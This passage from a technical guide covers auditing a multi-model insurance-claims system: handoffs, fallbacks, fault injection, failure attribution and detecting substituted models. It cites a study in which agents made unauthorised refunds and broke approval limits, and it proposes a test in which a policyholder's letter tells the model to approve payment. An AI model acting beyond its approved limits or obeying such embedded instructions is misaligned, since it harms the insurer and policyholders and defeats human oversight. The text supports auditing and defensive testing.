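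Omitting a prohibition can do more harm than omitting a fact. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office and computing tasks, with limits on what they could do without approval. Partway through, a summary replaced the conversation. Agents broke the limits in none of 100 runs when the summary included them, and in 87 of 100 when it left them out. In a customer-refund task, agents without the limits made unauthorised transfers in 48% of runs. The researchers removed the limits deliberately, so these figures measure the effect of an omission, not its frequency. In another part of the study, agents that still had the limits broke them in 9% of the runs where they had the opportunity.

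Workers can also be given too much context. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways of briefing workers on 50 tasks: the instruction alone, the controller's entire context, and a selection made by the controller. The selection scored best, and the full context scored lower because it contained irrelevant material. The insurer could have its software copy the key documents and all limits on payment word for word, and let the controller select from the rest.

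To test for omissions, the auditor can take 100 closed claims, mark the one fact that decides each, and search for it in every prompt the controller writes. If the fact is missing, the controller either never obtained it or failed to pass it on. If the fact is present but the verdict is wrong, the worker made the mistake. The auditor should also mark every statement in the prompts that has no basis in the claim file, because a search for missing facts would not catch an invented one.

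### Tool calls and private reasoning

A model that needs outside information, such as a policyholder's payment history, writes a tool call, a structured request for a program to carry out. Vendors use different formats for these calls. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes software that translates between them. Some vendors give each call an identification number and others don't, so the software creates the missing numbers. It also deletes any result that matches no call, because a mismatch causes errors at the vendor's interface. But if the deleted result was the payment history, the next model will decide without it. In Fugu-Ultra, any worker can make a tool call, so Sakana AI has to record which worker made each one and return the result to that worker.

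A translation that produces a wrong or missing value is worse than one that produces an error message, because the work continues. The auditor can send a fixed set of calls through the translation for every vendor, including empty fields, foreign currencies and two calls at once, and compare each executed request with the original. Counting the tool results before and after a change of model will show whether any were deleted.

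Private reasoning is harder to transfer. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and vendors encrypt this text or a representation of it. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models reject a request if a tool call in the current turn lacks the encrypted signature Gemini attached to it. A conversation history from another vendor's model has no such signatures, so Google offers dummy signatures that bypass the check. The request then succeeds, but Gemini has none of the earlier model's private reasoning.

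Even two models from the same vendor may be unable to share reasoning. Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking* says that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's interface drops that reasoning without an error and lists the omission in the response. If a Claude model refuses a request and a permitted fallback takes over, the fallback also works without the first model's reasoning. A help-centre article with the same title says the purpose is to stop others from training models on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also restricts transfers from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. A controller therefore can't recover the dropped reasoning, but it can ask the first model to write down its reasons in ordinary text.

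A model that has lost the earlier reasoning may repeat searches, contradict the plan or use many more tokens. The auditor can test for this by replaying old handoffs with and without a written explanation from the first model and comparing the decisions and costs. The controller's log should keep Anthropic's list of dropped reasoning and record every dummy signature, so that the auditor can find the affected claims.

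### Conflicting rules on refusals and instructions

Vendors also train their models to refuse different things. Suppose a claim includes photographs of a serious injury and model C replies that it must refuse to assess the file. A badly written controller could count this as a vote to refuse the claim. It could also treat the reply as an outage and send the file to a more permissive model. Switching models would be reasonable for an injury claim, but not if C had refused because someone was using the service to forge evidence. When a task is divided among models, each vendor's safeguards can examine only the part sent to its own model.

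A fallback can also drop the operator's instructions. Some Claude models do not accept system messages, which can carry those instructions, and Anthropic tells developers to leave such messages out of requests to these models. If the insurer used a system message to require human approval for every refusal, the replacement model would not receive that requirement.

The auditor can send every model the same set of sensitive but legitimate claims and some requests that they should all decline. The controller should record "no answer" separately from "pay" and "refuse". A second set should contain conflicting instructions, such as a policyholder's letter telling the reader to approve the payment, because a replacement model may follow an instruction that the original ignored.

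### Later models that follow earlier ones

A complete handoff can lead the next model to continue along the first one's path, a problem Sakana AI calls "orchestration collapse". The first worker to act on the user's files sets the direction, and later workers add little. To prevent this, Fugu-Ultra uses its access lists to isolate the workers in a workflow, and each sees a record of only its own actions.

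If Fugu-Ultra's workers were completely isolated, each would have to find the same files again, so they share a memory of previous workflows in the same conversation. If the insurer used Fugu-Ultra, model B could assess a leak without knowing how model A had searched the file. When the policyholder wrote back with a question, the new workflow would give both models the full history of the first. This saves time, but a mistake from the first workflow can reach every worker in the second.

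An auditor with access to the controller can measure how much A's history influences B by running B's step with and without that history on claims that A got wrong. If B repeats A's wrong verdict on 30% of these claims without the history and 60% with it, the history is doing harm. The same comparison on claims that A got right would show how much the history helps.

How far an error spreads depends on how the models are connected. Suppose each handoff has a 2% chance of losing a vital fact. In a chain of five handoffs, the chance that the fact gets lost somewhere is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If the controller briefs A, B and C separately and the losses are independent, the chance that at least two of them lack the fact is only 0.12%. But if the controller writes one summary and sends it to all three, that chance rises to 2%, and the vote offers no protection. The insurer should therefore send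 each voting model the original documents.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures in systems that forecast prediction-market outcomes. In one case, the models criticised each other's forecasts, and pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. In another, the models worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Central control stops models from persuading each other directly, but it makes them all depend on the controller, as the delegation experiments showed. These individual cases do not establish which structure spreads more errors overall.

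A model that summarises the others' answers can also drop a correct minority answer. The insurer can test for this by collecting closed claims on which only one of the three models was right and checking whether that model's verdict and reasons reach the reviewing model. If C alone was right on 80 claims but its reasons reached the reviewer on only 20, the summary dropped them on the other 60. The test should also include claims on which the lone model was wrong, to catch a reviewer that always sides with the minority.

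### Switching models during a task

The largest experiment on switching models partway through a task comes from Amazon. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents 58,000 times on 500 real software faults. They paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same vendor, either Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol. The second model always received the files the first had edited, along with the first model's full history, a summary of it, or no history.

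| Switch | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Switch with full history | Switch with no history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weak to strong | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT, weak to strong | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude, strong to weak | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT, strong to weak | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

The table gives the share of faults solved. A strong model that took over from a weak one with the full history recovered less than half of the difference between the two models. It did better without the weak model's history, while a weak model taking over from a strong one did better with the history. Switching from Claude Haiku to Claude Opus with the full history cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for using Opus from the start and $0.90 for abandoning Haiku's work and starting again with Opus. For the GPT pair, switching cost less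 than using the strong model throughout. An operator whose controller starts every task on a cheap model should therefore test whether restarting with the strong model is better than continuing from the cheap model's work.

The results depend on the kind of task. When the user's requirements arrived gradually over a conversation, switching from the weak Claude model to the strong one recovered 86% of the difference in quality, because the strong model was the first to have all the requirements. The same may be true of claims whose documents arrive over several weeks.

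KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied handoffs between models from different developers. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and had Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral continue from each point. Devstral reached a correct solution 34.3% of the time when given only the files and 49.2% when given the full history. Gemma's success rate rose from 42.5% to 49.2%, and Qwen's from 46.4% to 52.5%. Short notes produced smaller gains, which were statistically clear only for Devstral. Every form of history reduced repeated work.

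The two studies seem to conflict on whether the full history helps, but their conditions differed. KC and Budathoki's models were similar in size, whereas Ganz and colleagues found that the history was harmful when a weak model handed over to a much stronger one. KC and Budathoki also told the second model that the history came from earlier work and that it should check it. In Amazon's test of the full history, nothing indicated that the model had changed. The insurer could try adding such a notice, which would take almost no effort.

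Conversations are closer to claims handling than coding is. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model conduct a conversation and another write only the last reply. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models, mostly from different vendors, on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, and compared each result with the second model handling the whole conversation. On a test of following accumulated instructions, the effect ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points, when GPT-5-nano handed over to Claude Haiku 4.5, to a gain of 13, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 handed over to GPT-5-nano. Weak models often gained because they continued the correct format a stronger model had started.

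The effect was statistically significant for 18 pairs on this test and for 16 on a test of questions about a text, when chance alone would produce about four. In the second test, the last model could still see the text, but it sometimes kept the first model's wrong answers instead of rereading it.

An auditor may not have to test every pair of models. Khraishi and colleagues fitted a formula that adds two averages, one for how the first model affects its successors and one for how well the second model continues conversations that other models began. The formula explained 70% of the variation on one benchmark and 74% on the other. They recommend replaying old conversations up to a planned switch and letting the new model continue. The insurer can run this test on each fallback before it goes into use, starting with the pairs for which the formula predicts worse performance.

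### Outages, withdrawals and silent updates

Using several vendors protects against the failure of one only if the others keep working. Suppose each of three vendors is unavailable 0.5% of the time. If the outages are independent, all three will be down together for about four seconds a year. If a fifth of each vendor's downtime comes from a cloud service that they share, all three will be down together for almost nine hours. The models behind Google's gateway, for example, all run on Google's platform. Vendors on separate platforms can also fail together, because when one fails, its customers' controllers may all switch at once and overload its competitors.

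A controller that falls back to another host to avoid errors can cause more of them. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes an incident on January 23, 2026, in which Claude worked normally on Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's own platforms, but requests failed when a customer mixed platforms in one conversation. The failures came from invalid signatures on Claude's private reasoning. Anthropic advised customers to stop mixing platforms until it had fixed the problem.

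Withdrawals can last much longer. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models were withdrawn on June 12 and returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Sakana AI cited these controls when it launched Fugu, and promised that Fugu would route around any provider that restricted access. Neither model was in Fugu's pool, so the withdrawal did not test that promise.

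Switching to a worse model keeps the system running but makes its decisions less accurate. If the insurer's three models each err independently on 10% of disputed claims, replacing B with a model that errs on 20% raises the majority's error rate from 2.8% to 4.6%. The insurer might accept that for a few weeks. But if the controller replaces B with a second copy of A, and the two copies always agree, A's vote decides every claim and the error rate is 10%, even though the log still contains three votes. The replacement may also have weaker safeguards or lack the insurer's limits on payments.

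A disputed claim can usually wait until the next day, so the insurer could hold claims when a model is briefly unavailable and use a replacement only for longer absences, after testing it with the same prompts and voting rule. A service that has to answer within seconds, such as an emergency helpline, would have a stronger reason to switch at once and would need to test its fallbacks more thoroughly.

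A vendor can also change a model without changing its name. Khraishi and colleagues cite earlier research in which updates within one product line changed the models' behaviour. The insurer can detect such changes by running the same 300 closed claims every week. If B normally changes its verdict on 2% of them between runs, about six verdicts will change in a typical week. Eighteen changes would be five standard errors above normal, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The insurer can then compare the new verdicts with the known outcomes to see whether B has become better or worse. It cannot tell from this test whether the vendor officially updated the model or a host substituted another one.

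### Inserting faults on purpose

The insurer can test all these protections together by damaging a copy of the service. It should use closed claims with known outcomes and make sure no letters or payments leave the test system.

| Fault | How to insert it | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a model | Block the connection to model B halfway through a claim | Hold the claim or use an approved replacement, and record which |
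| Swap a model | Send B's requests to a weaker model but leave B's name in place | Raise an alarm when verdicts on known claims change |
| Truncate the context | Delete the plumber's report or the limit on payments from one handoff | Stop and ask for the missing item |
| Insert a known error | Change the date of the leak in A's answer before the review | Reject the answer and identify the wrong date |

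The auditor should first insert one fault at a time, so that the cause of any change is clear, and should vary which model and handoff the fault affects. The auditor should then combine faults, because a real outage often involves a new model and a shortened history at once. Some claims should contain no fault, because otherwise a system that raises an alarm on every claim would get a perfect score.

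For each run, the auditor records whether the system noticed the fault, how long that took and whether the final decision was right. The system can reach the right decision without noticing the fault. If B receives half the file and votes wrongly, A and C may outvote it, and the insurer won't find out about the broken handoff until a second model has a problem on the same claim. The auditor should count such a run as a missed fault.

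The number of runs limits what the auditor can conclude. If the system notices all of n inserted faults, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of missed faults is about 3/n. After 60 successful runs, the system could still be missing one fault in 20. The insurer would need about 300 successful runs for each kind of fault to lower that limit to one in 100.

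## Tracing a failure to a model, a handoff or the controller

When a complaint shows that an insurer wrongly refused a claim, someone has to work back to the cause, unlike in a test where the auditor inserted the fault and already knows where it is. Attribution means identifying the model, handoff or routing decision responsible for a failure. Attribution loss occurs when the available evidence no longer allows this. For example, if the operator kept the three votes on a claim but deleted the prompts, an auditor could see that models A and B voted wrongly, but could not tell whether they misread the plumber's report or never received it.

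### Two definitions of the responsible step

Researchers usually divide a trace into steps, each a single action by one model, and look for the step responsible for the failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines that step as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the task succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

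The definitions give different answers in an example from Chen and colleagues. One agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier accepts it. Correcting the fact would have prevented the failure, so Deng's definition assigns the failure to the agent that invented it. But the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error, so Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the verifier.

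The same thing can happen at the insurer if model A refuses a routine windscreen claim because it misreads the date on which the policy ended, and the reviewing model approves the refusal without checking the date. The policyholder would have been paid if A had read the date correctly or if the reviewer had checked it. Both steps are causes, and the insurer should record both because they need different repairs. It could give A the policy dates in a separate field and instruct the reviewer to compare them with the date of the damage.

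Chen's definition depends on whether recovery was possible, however unlikely. If a reviewer catches only one error in a hundred, every claim is still recoverable until the review ends, so the definition would attribute the other 99 errors to the reviewer. That may be reasonable if the insurer relies on the reviewer to catch errors, but it would hide a serious problem with model A.

Many failures also contain no single action that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failures by customer-service agents and found such an action in only 66 (11.1%). The share was about 2% for retail tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks. In the remaining failures, the agent stopped early or handed the task to a person while the goal was still reachable. If the insurer's controller closed a claim without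 asking for a missing invoice, no single action would have ruled out the right decision. In such cases, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which they describe as a convention.

Experts often disagree about the responsible step too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined every step of 289 traces. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which steps caused the failure. For instance, one expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts one that starts by writing code. The paper keeps all the answers and ranks the steps by the share of experts who blamed them. *ASCon* (2026) also allows several faulty agents and steps in one failure. An insurer could likewise keep all its analysts' answers and start by repairing the steps that every analyst blames.

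### Dividing blame among several models

Correcting one step at a time works for the windscreen claim but can fail when models vote. Suppose A, B and C all wrongly recommend refusing a water-damage claim. If the auditor corrects any one vote, the result is still two to one for refusal, so the auditor would trace the failure to none of the models, although all three were wrong. If C had voted correctly, the auditor would have traced it to both A and B, because correcting either vote would have produced a majority for payment.

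*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to failures that no single correction reverses. It selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This doesn't help with the unanimous vote, because correcting any one vote leaves the refusal unchanged.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, can divide the blame. The auditor imagines a version of the claim in which every model answered correctly, then puts the actual wrong answers back one at a time, in every possible order. A model's Shapley value is the average change that its wrong answer makes:

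Shapley value of model i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of models whose wrong answers are already back when model i's turn comes, and v is 1 if those answers are enough to cause the failure and 0 otherwise. In each of the six possible orders of three voters, the second wrong answer creates the wrong majority. Each model comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets a value of one third. For the windscreen claim there are two orders, and A and the reviewer each complete the failure in one, so each gets a half.

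| What went wrong | Single corrections that reverse the failure | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| A drafts a wrong refusal and the reviewer approves it | A's draft or the review | A 1/2, reviewer 1/2 |
| A and B vote wrongly, C votes correctly | A's vote or B's vote | A 1/2, B 1/2, C 0 |
| A, B and C all vote wrongly | None | 1/3 each |
| A, B and C all vote wrongly and the reviewer approves | The review | Reviewer 1/2, A, B and C 1/6 each |

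The second and third rows leave out the reviewing model. The last row includes it, and each voter's value falls from a third to a sixth, although the voters behaved as before. Shapley values therefore depend on which components the auditor chooses to include.

Equal values can also hide a common cause. If the controller sent all three voters a summary that left out the plumber's report, correcting that one handoff might have reversed the failure, and the voters may have judged sensibly from what they received. If the models instead share a misconception from their training, which the tests of shared errors suggest is common, replacing one of them would not have corrected the decision on this claim. A value of one third for each model describes the vote correctly but does not show which of these happened.

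*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to allocate responsibility for failures, and *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) uses them to divide rewards among language models in training. When outcomes vary from run to run, v, the value assigned to each combination of steps, is the probability of failure. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) estimated Shapley values for an artificial system that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. Their sum was 0.909, and the true total was 0.91. The number of combinations doubles with each extra step and passes a million at 20 steps, so Shah samples random orders of the steps instead of testing every combination. According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for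 Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such scores also depend on the structure of the workflow and on how consistently the evaluator judges the results.

These values measure effects on an outcome, not shares of legal liability, which also depends on duties, contracts and what each party could have foreseen. A vendor whose model cast one of three wrong votes would not owe a third of the compensation for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic aid rather than an automated mechanism for accountability, and warn that people who rely on it without human oversight could misjudge who was responsible.

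### How accurately models find the cause from a trace

Reading long traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, with the responsible agent and step labelled for each failure. The best method at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures but the responsible step in only 14.2%.

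Part of the difficulty was that Who&When's traces contain what each agent wrote but not the full prompts and context it received. Chen and colleagues concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from these outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures from three systems, with complete inputs, tool records and descriptions of each system. A GPT-4o-based method that could search these traces identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of failures and the responsible step in 30.3%, compared with about 54% and 17% from outputs alone. Removing only the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19%, so the inputs accounted for most of the difference. In the insurer's service, only the controller's records contain all of these inputs.

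A controller's mistakes may be especially hard to find because a bad division of the work may do no visible harm until much later. Planning and orchestrating agents caused 18% to 29% of the failures that Chen and colleagues collected. In Magentic-One, a system in which one orchestrator directs several specialised agents, the failures were concentrated in the early steps. Attribution identified 8% of the responsible steps in the first third of a trace, compared with 52% in the last third.

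Newer methods trace how the steps are connected before choosing one as the source of the failure. DeFA maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows those links forwards and backwards from each suspicious step. In one failure, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and step 19 reported five matching films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source, because the table at step 12 contained the missing film and step 19 only repeated the mistake.

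| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best early method (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete traces | Their own 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | Their own 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| DCFA, average of six models | Who&When, short traces | Not reported | 44.8% |
| DCFA, average of six models | Who&When, long traces | Not reported | 20.7% |
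| DeFA, best of three models | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, best of three models | Who&When Pro, text | 85.4% | 80.3% |

DCFA's short traces averaged about nine steps and its long ones about 52. The method took around 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per trace, compared with 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens for showing a model the whole trace and asking for the answer. That much time and computation is reasonable for a disputed insurance claim, but even DeFA chose the wrong step in nearly half of the Who&When failures.

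The scores in the last row are higher largely because of the benchmark. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its creators made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and inserting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known. Deng and colleagues also tried simply showing GLM-5.2 the whole trace. The model found 17.9% of the responsible steps in *Who&When* and 69.7% in *Who&When Pro*.

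Inserted errors can also leave clues that real ones would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the newer benchmark's systems. A simple word-based program that read each step's reasoning separately found the error in 95% to 100% of the runs. In one system, the recorded reasoning stopped immediately after the error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning to the later steps. General models lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses general models, so this problem probably affects it less, but an insurer should be wary of a tool trained on inserted errors.

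Naagarajan and Streif found that an even simpler shortcut, always naming the last step as the point of failure, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. An insurer should compare any attribution tool with this rule on its own past failures.

Reading a trace also cannot show whether an event caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that the MAST researchers often found poor verification in successful runs too. A careless review in a failed trace is therefore weak evidence that the review caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an earlier event should rerun the system with that event changed, or use a method that others have validated with such reruns.

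### Counterfactual replay

This kind of rerun is called counterfactual replay. For the windscreen claim, the auditor would run it in a copy of the service that cannot send letters or payments.

1. Restore the claim to its state just before the suspected step, including the file, the policy wording, the earlier messages and the tool results.
2. Put model A's original draft back and let the reviewing model continue, many times. These runs are the control.
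3. Restore the same state, correct the date and verdict in A's draft, and change nothing else.
4. Let the reviewing model continue from the corrected draft the same number of times.
5. Compare how often the final decision is wrong in the two sets of runs.

Suppose the decision is wrong in 40 of 50 control runs and in 5 of 50 corrected runs. Correcting A's draft then lowers the chance of a wrong refusal from 80% to 10%. The difference of 70 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 points, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 56 to 84 points. With only five runs of each kind, the interval would be about three times as wide.

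If the correction never spoils a decision that would have been right, it prevents 70 of every 80 wrong refusals. If the reruns also behave like the original service, there is an 87.5% chance that the correction would have prevented the original refusal. The control runs also show that the reviewer normally misses this error. If it had missed the error in only 2 of 50 runs, its approval of this refusal would have been unusual.

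*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this procedure to test how well 13 models diagnose failures in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model chose one step and one replacement action, and the original agent continued from there five times. The researchers then subtracted the success rate of five control runs, which repeated the original action, from the success rate of the corrected runs. The control matters because agents often recover by themselves. When the researchers restarted failed runs from a random step without correcting anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

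The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, but its lead over the other models could have been due to chance. There were five failures that none of the 13 models repaired. Models that diagnosed past failures well were also not necessarily as good at preventing new ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it was given the whole failed run, but by only 30.6 when it had to intervene during the run, before the outcome was known. An insurer should therefore test a reviewing model on live decisions as well as old failures.

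A successful repair does not necessarily identify the earliest cause. In one failure, the agent had left out a required email or sent an incomplete one. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five runs, compared with one of five in the control. Two others intervened earlier, telling the agent to look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in three runs, compared with none in the control. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent's successes fell from three in five runs to none.

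Shah's method has the same model redo the decision at one step and then reruns everything after it, so it doesn't need a corrected answer. An early, harmless step can look responsible, because restarting there also reruns the later, faulty step, which may then succeed. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. If restarting from A's draft rescued 40% of the runs but restarting from the review rescued none, the method would select A's draft. The selected step is similar to Chen's point at which failure becomes inevitable, except that Shah estimates it from repeated runs.

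### Why replay is harder across vendors

Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input. Shah notes that this happens even with the randomness set to zero, because the host processes requests in groups of varying size, which changes how its computers round numbers. An auditor who runs a model alone on their own computer with a fixed random seed can reproduce a run exactly, but the insurer's vendors may not make their models available for this. If they don't, the auditor has to compare groups of runs, as in the windscreen example.

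Replays can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. In a test without a language model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of an environment in which tools failed at random. Five restored copies of each state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and recording it removed every difference. An auditor should therefore compare unchanged replays with the original trace before testing any correction.

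The original model may also be unavailable. If A's vendor has retired the version that refused the windscreen claim, a replay with its successor shows only how the successor behaves. Policyholders can complain months after a decision, so the insurer should replay confirmed failures as soon as it learns of them. It could also use open-weight models where they are good enough and keep copies of the exact versions it used.

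An auditor also cannot edit a model's private reasoning, because it is encrypted. A replay that continues with model A might therefore contain a corrected draft alongside hidden reasoning that still supports a refusal. Removing the reasoning avoids this contradiction but also changes the model's input, so the auditor should treat the removal as a separate change and include control runs without the reasoning.

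The policyholder's payment history may also have new entries by the time of the audit, so the replay needs the tool results from the original date. Shah excludes real tools that have side effects, such as one that pays a claim. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that if a wrong action has already changed a database, correcting only the conversation produces a situation that could not have occurred. The auditor has to restore the database as well.

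Replays can also require a lot of computation. Testing six steps, with 50 control runs and 50 corrected runs per step, takes 600 continuations, each of which may involve several models. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) reduces the computation by sampling only the next decision, and Chen and colleagues watched only the next three steps. These shortcuts can show that a correction improves the next decisions, but not that the claim would have ended differently. When *CausalFlow* (2026) cannot run the steps, it has a model predict the outcome, and DCFA simulates its corrections in a similar way. An audit report should label such results as predictions.

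The insurer's models A, B and C vote without seeing one another's answers. To replay a case with A's vote corrected, the auditor can therefore keep the recorded votes of B and C, recount without calling any of the three models, and rerun only the review.

### What a trace must contain

Chen and colleagues collected traces that record the task, the system's design and settings, and each step's input, output and tool results. An auditor of a multi-vendor system also needs to know how the controller chose each model and what it passed on.

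| What to record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Claim number, step number, time, and links to earlier steps | Put calls to different vendors in order and see which results each step used |
| The complete input to each model, including instructions | Tell a model that misread a document from one that never received it |
| The complete output, including refusals, errors and unused answers | Find a correct minority answer that the vote or a summary discarded |
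| Every tool call, with its inputs, result and status | Find a failed search or a mistranslated request, and replay the step |
| The model requested, the name and version returned, the host and the settings | Repeat the call, or establish that the version no longer exists |
| The models the controller considered, their scores or probabilities, and why it rejected the others | Judge the routing decision and test the alternatives |
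| The version of the controller's rules or trained weights | Find out whether an update changed its choices |
| Documents omitted, text summarised and private reasoning dropped at each handoff | Locate lost information |
| Retries, fallbacks and changes of model | Find a replacement that never received an instruction |
| The votes, the voting rule, the reviewer's verdict and the final action | Recalculate the decision with one vote corrected |
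| The policy wording, database entries and random state at the time | Restore the situation for a replay |

Operators are probably most likely to leave the rejected options out of the log, because the service does not need them once the controller has chosen. Suppose the log records only that the controller classed a water-damage claim as routine and sent it to model A. The controller may have been almost certain, or it may have given "disputed" a probability of 49%. It may have preferred A to B, or B may have been unavailable. These cases need different repairs, and the auditor cannot tell from this log which occurred.

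Complete traces of insurance claims contain medical, financial and family details. Chen and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive fields before releasing a trace, but this can remove the inputs needed to identify what caused a failure. The insurer could restrict access to the full version, protect it from alteration, and keep it for as long as a policyholder can challenge the decision. It could give outside researchers a redacted copy.

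## Checking from outside which model answered

Even a complete trace is accurate only if each host names its model truthfully, and an auditor without access to the host's computers can usually check that name only against the returned text. A single response proves almost nothing, because two models can easily write the same sentence. But models differ in how often they produce particular responses, so the auditor can send many requests to the suspect service and compare its responses with those from a trusted source, such as the vendor's own interface.

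### Substitution and dilution

Substitution means serving a different model from the advertised one on every request. Dilution means doing so on only a fraction of requests. Let P be the advertised model's distribution of responses to a prompt, which gives the probability of each possible response, and let R be the replacement's distribution. The responses from the service then follow the mixture

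Q = (1 − e)P + eR

where e is the share of requests that go to the replacement. An honest service has e = 0, substitution is e = 1, and dilution is anything in between.

Dilution is harder to detect because most responses are genuine, but it can still be profitable. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's September 2026 prices as $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. A reseller that charged for Sol but sent a random 10% of requests to Luna would save 9.5% of its output costs if both models wrote answers of the same length.

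### How IRIS tests a service

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) introduced IRIS, a test for both substitution and dilution. The auditor requests short random strings, such as eight digits or sixteen zeros and ones, which language models are bad at producing. For example, with minimal reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b began 41% of its digit strings with 274, compared with 0.1% for a truly random source. The audit has five steps.

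1. The auditor collects strings from a trusted source of the advertised model and from candidate replacements, and labels each with the model that wrote it.

2. A program converts each string into 179 measurements, including how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. A classifier learns from the labelled strings to estimate the probability that a new string came from each model. The lower the probability for the advertised model, the higher the string's suspicion score.

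3. The auditor sets a threshold for the score, and any string above it counts as a telltale. Labelled strings that played no part in the training show how often the advertised model and each replacement produce telltales. From these rates the auditor calculates how many queries are needed, then fixes the threshold and the number before contacting the suspect service. Otherwise the auditor could keep adjusting the test until an honest service failed it.

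4. The auditor sends exactly that number of separate requests to the service and counts the telltales. One very long string would not do instead, because each symbol in it depends on the earlier ones.

5. If there are too many telltales, the auditor estimates e and compares the classifier's average output with the stored pattern for each candidate to name the replacement. If no pattern fits well, the replacement remains unknown.

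To check a suspected substitution, IRIS averages the scores of all the strings instead of counting telltales, because a replacement model would produce every string. This takes few queries. In tests with 17 commercial and open models, eight strings were enough to rank a replacement as more suspicious than the advertised model about 99% of the time.

### How many queries dilution requires

Suppose a telltale appears with probability 1% under model B and 50% under a cheaper replacement, and B's host sends 10% of the insurer's requests to the replacement. The chance of a telltale is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. In 100 queries, the auditor would expect one telltale from an honest host and 5.9 from this one. If the auditor flags the host at four or more telltales, there is a 1.8% chance of a false alarm and an 85% chance of detecting the substitution.

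To estimate e, the auditor uses the observed share of telltales, f, and the known rates for the advertised model, a, and the replacement, q:

estimated e = (f − a) / (q − a)

Six telltales in 100 queries give an estimate of (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.50 − 0.01), or about 10%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 20%, so 100 queries are enough to show that dilution is likely, but not how much the insurer has overpaid. If the replacement is unknown, q is unknown too, but it cannot exceed 1, so setting q to 1 gives a minimum estimate of about 5%.

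The table shows how many queries the auditor needs for an 85% chance of detection. The third column allows a false alarm rate of up to 2%. The last column covers the case where the advertised model never produces a telltale, so one telltale is enough to flag the host.

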